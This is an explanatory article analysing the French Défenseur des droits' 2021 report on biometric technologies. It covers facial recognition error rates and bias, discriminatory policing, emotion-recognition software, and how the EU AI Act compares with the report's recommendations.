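# The Défenseur des droits' 2021 report on biometric technologies and fundamental rights

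## What is the report, and which technologies does it cover?

The Défenseur des droits' *Technologies biométriques* (2021) is a report on technologies that recognise or judge people by their face, voice, fingerprints, gait or other features of body and behaviour. The Défenseur des droits is France's constitutional authority for the protection of rights, and the name refers to both the institution and the person who heads it. Its English texts, including *Biometrics* (2021), the translation of this report, call it the Defender of Rights. The French version, dated July 2021, has seventeen pages of text and 141 notes. *Technologies biométriques* argues that data protection law is necessary but cannot alone address the harm these technologies do, which extends to equality, freedom of assembly, children and access to public services.

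### The institution

France added the Défenseur des droits to its Constitution in 2008, as Article 71-1, and an organic law of 29 March 2011 set out its powers. Its constitutional task is to ensure that state administrations, local authorities and any other body with a public service mission respect rights and freedoms. The institution works in five fields: discrimination, the conduct of security forces, children's rights, access to public services and the protection of whistleblowers. The biometrics report draws on all but the last.

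People who think that someone has violated their rights can complain to the Défenseur des droits without bringing a court case, and the institution can also open cases on its own initiative. It investigates, makes recommendations, submits observations to courts and gives Parliament opinions on bills. It cannot make law, and ministers and companies decide how to respond to its recommendations. For example, after images appeared in 2020 of police officers beating Michel Zecler, it investigated and asked the minister to open disciplinary proceedings, but it could not discipline the officers itself. In *Pour que le droit n’oublie personne*, its review of 2020 to 2026, the Défenseur des droits (2026) counted 1,300 decisions with recommendations, 800 sets of observations before French courts and 61 opinions to Parliament.

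Claire Hédon headed the institution when the report came out. She was appointed in July 2020, when Jacques Toubon's term ended, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 74*, the record of a committee hearing. Her term ran until 2026. On 21 July of that year, members of Parliament approved the senator François-Noël Buffet as her successor by 43 votes to 39, according to Clavier (2026), in *Défenseur des droits : le Parlement valide la nomination de François-Noël Buffet*.

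### Why July 2021

The report grew out of *Algorithms* (2020), a declaration the Defender of Rights issued in May 2020, during Toubon's last months in office. The institution prepared it in partnership with the CNIL, France's data protection authority, and the two also organised a seminar on 28 and 29 May. The declaration explained how an algorithm can discriminate even if nobody has programmed it to use a forbidden criterion. One cause is unrepresentative training data. Developers had trained some facial recognition systems mostly on the faces of white men, and those systems made more errors on women and on people who are not white. Another cause is the use of criteria that look neutral. Some universities' admission algorithms took account of the school an applicant came from, which can work against young people of foreign origin in the Paris region, where housing and schooling are heavily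 segregated. Victims seldom notice the discrimination because it shows up in group statistics and not in any single refusal.

In response, the Defender of Rights asked for training for the people who design and buy such systems, research on European cases (most existing studies concerned American ones), and broader transparency requirements. It also wanted the impact assessments already required by data protection law to cover discrimination explicitly, and systems to be checked regularly after deployment, much as medicines are monitored for side effects.

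A year later the Défenseur des droits took up biometrics because it considered the consequences of bias especially acute there and wanted to "anticipate" future complaints. The report draws on published research, the press, decisions of courts and regulators, and the institution's own earlier work, such as a 2017 survey on police identity checks. It is not based on biometric complaints that the institution had investigated.

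French legislation also prompted the report. In late 2020 Parliament was debating a bill on "global security", part of which concerned the images that security forces capture, and the Défenseur des droits warned in an early opinion of risks to privacy. The Constitutional Council, which reviews statutes before they take effect, ruled on the bill's police drone provisions on 20 May 2021, five days before it became law. The Council observed that drones can film very large numbers of people anywhere without their noticing, and it insisted on specific safeguards. According to the Défenseur des droits, it left in place an explicit ban, in Article 47, on running facial recognition software on drone images. The ban did not cover fixed surveillance cameras or police body cameras, and the report's main demand on police use starts from that difference.

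Remote identification was still experimental in France at the time, but the Défenseur des droits took the parliamentary debates and the approaching 2024 Paris Olympics as signs of a wish to go further. Bill no. 4127, before the Assemblée nationale, proposed a framework for experiments with facial recognition, including scientific analysis and a public consultation. The Senate's law committee had been studying the subject since October 2020, according to *La reconnaissance biométrique dans l'espace public* (Daubresse, de Belenet and Durain, 2022), which describes a public divided between supporters of a moratorium on all biometric technologies and people who stress the potential benefits. In April 2021, the European Commission had proposed the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence. In July 2021 a national authority could still hope to influence the text, which did not become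 law until 2024.

### Authentication, identification and assessment

A biometric system uses a sensor to record some feature of a person. Software converts the recording into a numerical record, called a biometric template, which the system can compare with others. A face template, for example, includes the distance between the eyes and the shape of the chin. French police began collecting suspects' fingerprints as early as 1902. For a long time biometrics had only a few well-defined uses, such as secure passports, but machine learning multiplied them. The Défenseur des droits grouped current systems by purpose.

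**Authentication** checks one person against one template to confirm that they are who they claim to be. The report's example is PARAFE, the automated gates at border crossings. The gate makes a template from the traveller's face, and software compares it with the one stored on the chip of their biometric passport, so no central database is needed. Travellers know that a check is taking place and learn at once if it fails, and can then try again or take another route. A phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner works the same way, with an encrypted template on the device. Authentication does not always leave people so much control. As early as 2000, the CNIL gave an unfavourable opinion on a school canteen's plan to admit pupils using a fingerprint database.

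**Identification** compares a person's template with many others to find out who the person is or whether they are on a list. For example, a football club that wants to keep out banned supporters could load their templates into a database, film everyone who arrives, and compare a template of each face with every entry. The CNIL issued a warning in February 2021 over facial recognition at the stadium of FC Metz, a club in eastern France. In identification, the operator holds the templates, and people may not know that the camera is being used for anything more than filming. The software also has to process every face in the crowd to find a wanted one, so nearly everyone it examines is someone nobody is looking for.

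Identifying people at a distance, generally without their participation, is usually called remote biometric identification. It can happen in real time or later, from recordings. The Défenseur des droits stressed a related distinction between "active" technologies, to which people knowingly present a finger or face, and "passive" ones, which collect the information without any action by the person. Its main privacy concern was passive identification with a central database. People can refuse to use a fingerprint reader, but they can avoid a street camera only by staying off that street.

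The report calls a more recent group of technologies **assessment systems**. Instead of identifying people, some of these systems infer emotions, personality traits or intentions, while others sort people into categories such as sex, age, hair colour, ethnicity, or sexual or political orientation. The software compares a person's features with patterns it has learned from recordings of other people, then produces a score or a label. It can do this without keeping a template under anyone's name.

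The Défenseur des droits returned most often to the example of scored job interviews. Itwapp, a French company, offered employers recorded video interviews with automatic scoring. Its software transcribed candidates' answers and rated them on intonation, fluency, verbal ability, speed and content. It related these data to the "Big Five", a standard personality test, and ranked the applicants in less than three minutes. Candidates know they are being interviewed but may not know what the software measures. In other settings, people may not even know they are being assessed, as with systems that purportedly detect from shoppers' gait how likely they are to steal.

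This category has unclear boundaries. Itwapp stated that it did not analyse faces because the technology was far from ready, yet the note that reports this also describes Itwapp's software as sorting candidates by their facial expressions. The content of an answer is hardly a biometric feature. The category is still useful because it groups tools that raise the same legal problem, but "biometric" in this report covers more than matching bodies to records. The types can also overlap, since an operator can use the same camera to identify people and to assess them.

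### False positives and false negatives

All these systems are probabilistic. A matching system estimates how similar two templates are, and its operator chooses how similar they must be to count as a match. The system can report a match where there is none (a false positive) or miss a true one (a false negative). Requiring greater similarity reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and who is harmed by each error depends on the use. At the stadium, a false positive turns away a supporter who isn't banned, and a false negative lets in one who is. At the border gate, a false negative delays an honest traveller, and a false positive lets someone through with another person's passport.

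In note 66 of the English version, the Defender of Rights reversed these definitions, calling a missed match a false positive. The French original has the same mistake, so it did not come from the translation. It barely affects the argument, because the main text always mentions the two kinds of error together. A later note, on an experimental lie detector for border crossings, uses "false positive" correctly, for travellers whom the machine wrongly flags.

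The terms fit assessment systems less well. If a gate rejects a traveller, an officer can check the passport to confirm who the person is, but if interview software wrongly labels a candidate nervous, no document can prove the error.

### The gap in data protection law

The GDPR, the EU's general data protection regulation, has applied since 2018. Its Article 9 forbids the processing of "special categories" of personal data, often called sensitive data, unless an exception applies, such as a person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest. These categories are data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership; genetic data; data about health, sex life or sexual orientation; and biometric data processed to identify a person uniquely. A separate text, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, applies to the police.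 Its Article 10 permits biometric identification only where it is strictly necessary.

Much of the report depends on the condition that Article 9 covers biometric data only when it is used to identify someone. A system that picks a face out of a crowd meets this condition. A system that listens to a candidate's voice for signs of nervousness may use the same kind of recording, but it falls outside Article 9 because it does not seek to establish who is speaking. The English version says this exclusion holds "in principle", while the Défenseur des droits wrote "a priori" in French, which is closer to "on the face of it". Both versions add that the interpretation is not yet settled. Another passage declares private uses of biometric technologies forbidden unless an Article 9 exception applies, but that can be true only of uses that identify people.

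The gap is probably somewhat narrower than the Défenseur des droits suggested. Article 9 of the GDPR lists ethnic origin and sexual orientation separately from biometric data, so software that sorts faces by either has a good chance of being covered even if the rule on biometric data doesn't apply. Article 9 does not list emotions, personality, age or sex. The GDPR's general rules, including the duty to collect no more data than the purpose requires, apply to all of these systems, so assessment systems are mostly exempt only from the additional, stricter rules.

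Article 95 of the French Data Protection Act prohibits profiling that discriminates against people on the basis of sensitive data. The Défenseur des droits pointed out that sex is not a category of sensitive data, although it is one of the grounds on which a law of 27 May 2008 prohibits discrimination. If hiring software gives lower marks to women because it learned from recordings of men, discrimination law covers the result, but the special protection for sensitive data does not. A rejected applicant would have to bring a discrimination claim, and she would first have to find out that the software had treated women differently, which the employer who bought it may not know either. Adding sex to the list of sensitive data would not fully solve the problem, since software can reach the same result through data that nobody regards as sensitive but that correlate with sex or origin.

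## Why does the report say these tools threaten privacy and equality, and does its evidence hold?

The Défenseur des droits described some harms that happen when a biometric system makes a mistake and others that happen when it works exactly as its operator intended. Face recognition has become much more accurate since 2021, which weakens the arguments about mistakes more than the others.

### Anonymity and leaks

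Most people in a crowd are anonymous in practice, because anyone can see them but hardly anyone knows who they are. Cameras that identify faces remove this protection. They can also recognise the same person again at the next corner, so an operator can follow someone across a city. The Défenseur des droits pointed to two companies, the American Clearview AI and the Polish PimEyes, that had collected photographs from social networks and sold access to the resulting databases. A customer with a single photo of a stranger could find out who it was. (The report mentions a Swedish sanction against one of the companies, but the decision it cites concerned police who had used the app unlawfully.)

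The report's other privacy argument is that biometric data can leak. People can change a stolen password, but not their face or fingerprints, and every new central database is another place the data can leak from. The Défenseur des droits cited press reports of a major breach in 2019 in a system used by banks, UK police and defence firms. The risk is much smaller when the data is stored on a phone or passport, since a thief who breaks into one gets only one person's data.

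Better accuracy does not help with any of these problems, and it makes the loss of anonymity worse because a system that misses fewer faces is better at tracking people.

### Errors and who suffers them

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a police camera and ten of them are on a watchlist. The system detects 90% of the people on the list and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. This produces 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so roughly eleven alerts in twelve point to the wrong person. False alerts outnumber true ones because so few people in the crowd are on the list. The operator could still truthfully say that the system is right about 99.9% of the people who aren't on it. Even with a false positive rate ten times lower, there would be about 10 false alerts for the 9 true ones.

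This arithmetic explains a dispute over British police trials. Campaigners divided the false matches by the number of alerts and announced that 98% of alerts were wrong, while others divided by the number of faces scanned and got a tiny percentage. In *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial*, Fussey and Murray (2019) described both methods but instead counted only the matches that officers had verified by checking someone's identity in the street.

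The Défenseur des droits took its London figures from this study. Fussey and Murray observed six deployments between June 2018 and February 2019, which produced 42 alerts they could analyse. Officers in the control room dismissed 16 as not credible. They tried to stop the other 26 people, lost four in the crowd, and checked the identity of 22. The system had matched 14 of the 22 wrongly and 8 correctly.

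The numbers in the 2021 report are therefore right, but the English version is wrong to call the 22 people "arrested". Officers stopped them for an identity check. The French word, "interpellés", can mean either stopped or arrested. Officers did arrest some people after a match, in some cases for a lesser offence because the courts had already dealt with the serious one on the watchlist.

Twenty-two checks are too few to justify the two decimal places in the report's "63.64%". More importantly, all 14 wrong matches had got past a human reviewer. Police forces often present human review as the safeguard against machine error, but Fussey and Murray found the officers' judgement of matches "extremely unreliable". Their total does not show whether the errors affected any group more than others.

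The Défenseur des droits based that claim on other research, including *Gender Shades* (2018) by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested three companies' software on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The worst program misidentified the sex of 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none misidentified the sex of more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. But this software guessed people's sex rather than matching faces to identities, so in the report's terms it was an assessment system. *Gender Shades* is strong evidence that developers had neglected dark-skinned women, but only indirect evidence about police watchlists.

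The US National Institute of Standards and Technology provided more direct evidence in 2019, when it tested face matching itself on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people from US government databases. In the main results, which Explore AI Ethics (2019) reproduced, false positives differed by a factor of 100 between countries of origin. They were most common for West African, East African and East Asian faces and least common for Eastern European ones. Women had more false positives than men, and rates were also higher for children and the elderly. Several algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces, which fits the Défenseur's explanation that training data are a large part of the problem.

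An average error rate can hide such differences. In the example above, suppose that 20,000 of the passers-by belong to a minority with a false positive rate of 0.3%, and that the rate for the other 80,000 is 0.05%. There are still about 100 false alerts, but 60 of them fall on a fifth of the crowd. The Défenseur des droits therefore wanted error rates to be independent of legally protected characteristics. It did not consider it sufficient to offer an alternative, such as a staffed desk beside an automated gate. If the gate keeps rejecting members of one group, they will always have to use the desk.

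When the report came out, three Black men in the United States were known to have gone to jail because of false matches. By March 2026 there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, spent 11 hours in detention over a carjacking, although footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. These cases prove the harm is real, but calculating an error rate would also require the number of searches police ran.

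The first major court decision on police use of facial recognition came in Britain. Ed Bridges believed that police had scanned his face at a peaceful protest against the arms trade and while he was Christmas shopping (Fussey and Murray, 2023). In August 2020 the Court of Appeal in London ruled that South Wales Police had acted unlawfully. The rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, and the data protection impact assessment was deficient. The force had also not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex, though the court did not find that it was. The Defender of Rights summarised the point about bias correctly, but its note cites the 2019 High Court judgment, which Bridges had lost.

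Accuracy has improved a great deal since then. Grother, a NIST scientist, has shown "broad durable gains" between 2017 and 2026, using one American company's algorithms as his example, and has warned that users may keep running old software. In August 2026 the vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its latest algorithm made over 40% fewer identification errors on border photographs than its 2025 entry in NIST's test. It also claimed to be in the top tier for fairness in false positives. NIST ran the test, but the company is advertising its own results.

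NIST still measures how error rates differ between groups. The table in its *FRTE Demographics*, last updated in March 2025, compares them by age, sex and race for one-to-one matching, and its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) covers searches of large databases. In its 2019 test, NIST sorted people by recorded race or country of birth rather than skin colour, so its results are not exactly comparable with those of *Gender Shades*.

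These improvements weaken the Défenseur's argument about errors more than any of its other arguments, though how much in practice depends on the operator. NIST notes that false negatives depend strongly on image quality. A street camera films people who are moving, in poor light or looking away. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to spot alleged shoplifters, and false matches led to confrontations with customers and the search of an 11-year-old girl. According to the Federation of American Scientists, regulators found more false positives in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities, and barred the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

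### Discrimination without errors

The Défenseur des droits complained that the debate about accuracy had for too long obscured how a system that is almost always right can still discriminate, because people decide where to use it and whom to look for.

Suppose two districts each have 10,000 people, including 200 offenders, and the police use a system that never makes a mistake. If they scan 90% of the people in the first district and 10% in the second, they will find 180 offenders in the first and 20 in the second. An offender in the first district is nine times as likely to be caught as one in the second, and an innocent resident is nine times as likely to be scanned. If the police treat these results as a measure of crime, the first district appears to have nine times as many offenders, which seems to justify sending the cameras back there. A force with independent evidence of more crime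 in one district might be able to defend such a deployment, but there is no such evidence to find here because both districts have the same number of offenders.

The Défenseur des droits cited its own research on identity checks to argue that French police might use cameras this unevenly. Interviewers questioned 5,117 people in early 2016 for its *Enquête sur l'accès aux droits* (2017). Of the men under 25 who said others saw them as Black or Arab, 80% reported at least one check in the previous five years, compared with 16% of the other respondents.

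The 2021 report says that these young men are "therefore" twenty times more likely to be checked, but 80% is only five times 16%. Twenty times 16% would be 320%, which is impossible for a probability. The figure comes from a logistic regression, a statistical model that compares odds. A share of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and a share of 16% means odds of about 0.19 to 1, so the first is about 21 times the second. After adjusting for place of residence, education and financial situation, the Défenseur des droits arrived at 20. It had already described this as a probability in 2017, and the 2021 report repeated the mistake.

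The 2021 report also states that more than 80% of the men in the survey had never been checked in those five years. The true figure for all men is 77.4%, and the claim relies on the 82.6% figure for men perceived as white. More seriously, the survey included at most 299 men of any age who were perceived as Black or Arab, so the 80% figure for those under 25 must come from a small number of people.

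None of this removes the gap, but the 2021 report drew a stronger conclusion from it than the survey had. In 2017 the Défenseur des droits wrote that the data could not determine whether the pattern amounted to racial profiling. Four years later it described "strong discriminatory practices based on origin". Droits & Libertés' *Contrôles d’identité discriminatoires* (2026) also accepts that such research cannot establish discrimination in the sense courts require, but maintains that it shows the scale of a social fact. Courts have dealt with individual cases, and in November 2016 France's highest civil court issued three rulings on the State's liability for discriminatory checks.

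The Défenseur des droits repeated the survey between October 2024 and January 2025, with 5,030 people. According to its *Relations police/population* (2025), police had checked 26% of the population in the previous five years, up from 16%. Most of the increase came from simple requests for identity papers, and it extended to groups that police had seldom checked before. Young men perceived as Black, Arab or North African were four times as likely to be checked as the rest of the population, and twelve times as likely to undergo an intensive check, such as a search, an order to leave or a trip to the police station.

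This "four times" and the "five times" of 2016 are probably different measures. About a quarter of other people were checked, so four times their share would be practically every young man in the group. The new figure is therefore more likely a ratio of odds, and the comparable 2016 figure is twenty. On that reading, the gap in who gets checked at all has narrowed considerably, partly because police now check many more people of every kind. The gap in intensive checks remains very wide.

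This may not fully apply to cameras. An officer picks out one person from those who walk by, whereas a camera scans them all, so automation could make checks at any one spot less selective. The Défenseur des droits did not discuss this possibility. But someone still has to choose where the cameras go, and a watchlist compiled from police records will reflect whom police stopped in the past. The institution particularly feared that police would concentrate cameras in areas where many young Black and Arab men live and combine them with fines sent by post, which would allow hundreds of instant checks. Such automatic fines also ignore circumstances, as disabled drivers in France have already found with parking tickets. A city that uses cameras to locate homeless people could send them help or drive them away.

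### The chilling effect

People who think they are being watched may stay away from a demonstration or keep quiet at one. The Défenseur des droits argued that the fear of surveillance is enough to cause this chilling effect, regardless of how many cameras there are. Protesters rely on what it called group anonymity. It also cited a UN special rapporteur's warning that biometrics could keep refugees and asylum seekers away from basic services, and added that some migrants might give up health care they are legally entitled to, even in an emergency, for fear of being identified.

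It is plausible that biometric surveillance keeps people away from marches and hospitals, but the evidence is thin. The sources are mostly speeches, legal opinions and reports by UN experts, and the Défenseur des droits gave no count of people who had stayed away. Fussey and Murray's London study cites a survey of 1,092 Londoners in which 57% found police use of live facial recognition acceptable, but only 45% of those aged 16 to 24 did. The survey measured opinion, not behaviour. The study's observation that police stopped some people because they had avoided the cameras is more telling, since someone who wants to stay anonymous on the way to a protest then has to choose between being scanned and looking suspicious.

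More accurate software would not remove this deterrent, because a protester who fears that the police will learn her name has more reason to fear a system that identifies people correctly.

### Children

Remote biometric systems in public places scan children along with everyone else, even though European law gives children's data special protection and makes their best interests a primary consideration. The Défenseur des droits considered the processing itself a serious risk, even if the operator deletes the data immediately. It cited the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, which found it hard to see how the fight against terrorism and serious crime could justify processing the faces of children too young to be criminally responsible. This objection doesn't depend on how accurate the systems are, although the higher false positive rates that NIST found for children in 2019 add to the risk.

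The report's examples come from schools. Sweden's data protection authority penalised a school for using facial recognition to check attendance, and in 2019 the CNIL objected to a trial of facial recognition gates at two French high schools. Both authorities considered the consent invalid and the technology disproportionate, since badges would have sufficed. Data protection law worked in these cases, which weakens them as evidence of its limits. But French schools have not needed authorisation to install such systems since 2018, so an unlawful one may run for some time before anyone objects.

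### Emotions, personality and disabled candidates

The Défenseur des droits was most critical of software meant to read people's emotions or character. Its best source was *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues of more than 1,000 studies on whether people's faces reliably show what they feel. Adults scowled only about 30% of the time when they were angry, and people also scowl for other reasons, such as when they concentrate. That is better than chance, so a face carries some information about emotion, but far too little to judge an individual by.

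The evidence about personality was weaker. The Defender of Rights wrote that it is "not scientifically possible" to infer personality traits from someone's appearance, intonation or behaviour alone. But to show that such tools predict job performance badly, it cited a newspaper column about ordinary personality tests, not a study of interview software. The companies that sell the software should still have to prove that it works, and the report observed that nobody had independently audited its effectiveness.

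Progress in face recognition does not carry over to emotion recognition. Software that estimates age can be checked against dates of birth, and according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, both average errors and differences between groups were falling among the newest algorithms in May 2026. Emotions have no equivalent record. Developers can train software to match the labels that human observers give to faces, but a perfect score would show only that the software reproduces the observers' guesses.

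The EU has nevertheless funded an attempt to detect lies in this way. The iBorderCtrl project began in 2016 and ran tests at land borders in Hungary, Latvia and Greece. A computer questioned travellers through a loudspeaker and analysed their "micro-expressions" by webcam. It flagged suspected liars for further checks by border guards and sent everyone else to a faster queue. The system reportedly had a success rate of about 75%, from which the Défenseur des droits inferred that it might wrongly suspect a quarter of travellers. That holds if the system is also right about 75% of honest travellers. If 100 out of 10,000 travellers were lying, it would then flag 75 liars and 2,475 people telling the truth.

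In recruitment, the report's main concern was the effect on disabled candidates, who are rare in the recordings used to train hiring software. If a candidate's face, posture or speech differs from the norm, the software may give her a low score even if she could do the job just as well. Laurence Devillers, a professor of artificial intelligence at Sorbonne University, asked what happens to people who stutter, speak slowly or have an accent. The software might also pick up signs of a psychological condition, and rejecting someone for that would be discrimination on grounds of health. The Défenseur des droits based its reasoning on how such systems learn and gave no measurements of how disabled candidates score. HireVue, a large American provider, announced in January 2021 that it would stop analysing candidates' faces, but it continued to analyse their voices, so the change did not help candidates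 who stutter.

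## What did the report want banned, and how far does EU law go?

In its 2021 report, the Défenseur des droits asked the French Parliament for one new ban, on facial recognition in police surveillance cameras. It proposed limits and checks for everything else, even where its criticism seemed to justify a ban. By 2023 it also wanted a ban on software that assesses emotions. The EU's AI Act partly enacts both bans.

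### Live identification by police

European law allows interference with fundamental rights only if it is necessary (nothing less intrusive would do) and proportionate (the benefit justifies the harm). The Defender of Rights found it "difficult to conceive" how real-time identification in public places could currently pass this test, because of bias and the danger of misuse, for example by an officer looking for someone without a valid reason. The word "currently" left open the possibility that it could pass later.

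Parliament had just banned facial recognition on images from police drones, and the Défenseur des droits argued that this ban should "logically be extended" to CCTV and body cameras. The software analyses faces in the same way whichever camera recorded them. The analogy is imperfect, though, since the Constitutional Council had worried about drones partly because they can follow people unnoticed.

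If Parliament did authorise the technology, the report said police should use it only for the most serious offences. Each use would need a separate authorisation from the CNIL, a certification authority or a court, with limits on time and place.

The AI Act is much closer to the fallback than to the ban. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text, reproduces Article 5, which lists the prohibited practices. It forbids police to use real-time remote identification in publicly accessible places unless this is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

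- finding specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing persons;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- locating or identifying someone suspected of an offence listed in an annex, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

The annex lists sixteen kinds of offence, including murder, rape, drug trafficking and armed robbery. The Commission had proposed a longer list and a three-year threshold. The threshold refers to the maximum sentence the law allows, so a suspect who would probably get six months can still qualify.

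Police must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and get authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority, which must limit the period, the area and the people sought. In an emergency they can start without authorisation and apply for it within 24 hours, but if it is refused they must stop and delete everything. The full ban applies in any country that has not passed a law allowing these exceptions.

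In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban real-time identification without exceptions, but national governments insisted on restoring the exceptions. Article 5 does not apply to a shop or football club that scans faces for its own purposes, though the GDPR still does. The whole Act also excludes systems used exclusively for national security.

### Searching recordings

The camera ban that the Défenseur des droits wanted did not distinguish between live images and recordings, whereas the AI Act treats recordings much more leniently. The Act defines real-time identification as happening "without a significant delay", which includes short delays meant to get round the rule, but it does not specify how many minutes count as significant.

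Suppose someone breaks a window during a demonstration. If the police compare every face in the crowd with a watchlist as people march past, that is real-time identification, and they would need one of the Article 5 exceptions. If they save the footage and run the suspect's face through a database the next day, Article 26(10) applies instead. It normally requires authorisation within 48 hours for a targeted search for a suspect, but it exempts the initial identification of a potential suspect based on verifiable facts linked to the offence. Identifying the window-breaker would probably fall under that exemption.

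Article 26(10) forbids untargeted searches with no link to an offence, a threat of one or a missing person, but it does not limit searches to a list of serious offences. The report had insisted that police should not use biometric identification for just any offence, and the EU did not adopt that limit for recordings. The Law Enforcement Directive still requires strict necessity, so a court could find a search for a petty offender unlawful, but it would have to decide case by case.

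### From criticising emotion software to a ban

In its 2021 report, the Défenseur des droits addressed its recommendations on emotion and personality software to sellers and buyers rather than to Parliament. It urged them to discard unproven methods and reminded employers that French labour law already requires recruitment techniques to be relevant to their purpose. It argued that such tools lack a scientific basis, but cited other people's call for a ban rather than asking for one itself.

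On 18 June 2021, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion on the draft AI Act. They asked for a ban on automated recognition of human features in publicly accessible places, whoever operates it. They also wanted to ban software that sorts people by ethnicity, gender, or political or sexual orientation, and to ban emotion recognition except in narrow cases such as some medical uses. The Défenseur des droits asked for less in its report, published a few weeks later.

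The Défenseur des droits next conducted an opinion poll, *Perception du développement des technologies biométriques en France* (2022). Between 21 and 26 January 2022, 2,016 adults answered an online questionnaire. The sample matched the population by sex, age, occupation, region and size of town. Of those questioned, 72% had heard of biometric technologies, but only 29% knew precisely what they were. Nearly three quarters thought the development of these technologies was a good thing, and 78% trusted the police to use them properly.

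Respondents were much less favourable to particular uses. Some 63% opposed being identified without their knowledge, 65% opposed analysis of their behaviour in a job interview, and 56% opposed behavioural analysis even to prevent shoplifting. A third said they would hesitate to attend a demonstration where police used biometrics, or would stay away. This is better evidence of a chilling effect than the 2021 report had, although people who say they would stay away may still go.

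The institution emphasised that 84% of respondents wanted stronger legal protection, but this combines 47% who called it an absolute priority with 37% who called it important but not a priority. The question also included the stated purpose of better protecting people's rights, which is hard to oppose. Other answers were inconsistent. Almost 70% believed the technologies could not make mistakes, yet 64% accepted that they might work less well on some people because of their physical characteristics. The poll shows wide unease about being assessed, but it is weak support for any particular law.

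The Défenseur des droits published *Les technologies biométriques* in July 2023, as number 58 in its series of short reform proposals. The paper asked Parliament to ban any use of biometric tools to assess emotions. It also asked for clearer rules on keeping biometric data for research, with guarantees that nobody could identify the people concerned.

The position on facial recognition hardened much less. A note in the 2022 survey said real-time identification "cannot" be considered necessary and proportionate at present, but the 2023 sheet returned to "difficult to conceive". The sheet repeated the call to extend the drone ban and kept the fallback, but no longer listed courts among the bodies that could authorise use.

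### What the AI Act does about assessment

The 2021 report's main legal complaint was that the GDPR's special protection covers biometric data only when someone uses it to identify a person. The AI Act drops that condition from its definition of biometric data. Software that analyses a candidate's voice for signs of nervousness therefore comes under the Act's biometric rules even if it doesn't try to identify the speaker.

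Article 5 forbids the use of AI to infer emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 interpret "workplace" as including recruitment, so an employer can no longer use software that rates applicants as nervous from their voice or face. But personality is not an emotion, so the ban does not clearly cover a tool that scores conscientiousness from the same recording, and software that analyses only a transcript uses no biometric data. Both tools would still count as high-risk because they evaluate job candidates.

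The ban on emotion recognition also applies only in workplaces and schools. Emotion recognition in shops or at borders remains lawful if it meets the Act's other rules, so a new iBorderCtrl would be high-risk but not prohibited. The same is probably true of software marketed as able to spot thieves by their gait, unless it breaches a separate ban on predicting crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Operators generally have to tell people that an emotion recognition system is in use. The Défenseur des droits therefore got only part of the complete ban it requested in 2023, but that part covers the areas that had worried it most.

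The 2021 report endorsed a recommendation by the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation, on software that sorts people into categories. The recommendation would ban the use of facial recognition solely to determine someone's skin colour, beliefs, sex, ethnic origin, age, health or social condition, unless the law provided safeguards against discrimination. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. This ban does not mention sex, age or health, and it exempts some labelling of lawfully acquired images, including in police work.

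The EU went further than the report on face databases. The Défenseur des droits had described companies that built them from social networks but made no specific recommendation about this practice. Article 5 forbids creating or expanding such databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV.

### Controls, and when they begin

The report's other recommendations concerned systems that would remain legal. It called for minimum accuracy rates, with particular attention to protected groups, but proposed no figures. It also asked operators to make redress easier for victims of discrimination.

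The Défenseur des droits also insisted that public services must never depend on biometric identification, however accurate. Its example was Alicem, a government app that used facial recognition to create a digital identity. France's highest administrative court had accepted the app in 2020 because people could log in to the same services another way. The Défenseur des droits pointed out that people have no such alternative in a street, where the camera scans everyone.

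The Défenseur des droits repeated its 2020 request that data protection impact assessments cover discrimination, and also wanted controls to consider children's rights. According to the report, operators in practice look only at matters such as people's rights to correct or delete their data. They also carry out the assessment themselves, which allows them to steer the result.

The report made a similar recommendation for public procurement. The French government's digital directorate reviews State computer projects worth more than 9 million euros, mainly for their cost. The report proposed revising that threshold and adding an assessment of discrimination and other rights. The 2023 sheet kept the rights assessment but dropped the proposal to change the threshold. Since the decree concerns the State's own systems, the review would not cover cameras bought by a town, whatever their price.

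The Défenseur des droits repeated its 2020 call for regular monitoring after deployment and asked for an independent audit of every assessment system. It was only partly right in believing that the Commission's draft already required an outside audit for remote identification, because Article 43 of the draft let a company check its own product if it followed official European technical standards. The final Act extends both the audit requirement and this exemption to emotion recognition and to sorting people by sensitive characteristics.

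| Request | What the AI Act provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No facial recognition in CCTV or police body cameras | Exceptions for live use; searches of recordings allowed | Refused |
| Failing that, live use only for grave offences, with case-by-case authorisation | Listed offences, serious threats and missing persons; prior authorisation except in emergencies | Largely met |
| The same limits for recordings | Any offence; no authorisation for a first identification | Partly met |
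| Legal ban on assessing emotions (2023) | Ban at work and in education | Partly met |
| Limits on sorting people by protected characteristics | Ban on inferring race, beliefs and sexual orientation, but not sex, age or health | Partly met |
| Minimum accuracy, including for protected groups | "Appropriate" accuracy and checks for bias, but no fixed minimum | Partly met |
| Easier redress | Complaints to a regulator and a right to an explanation of some decisions | Partly met |
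| Non-biometric access to public services | No rule | Not addressed |
| Discrimination checks before use | Rights assessment by public bodies and some private ones | Partly met |
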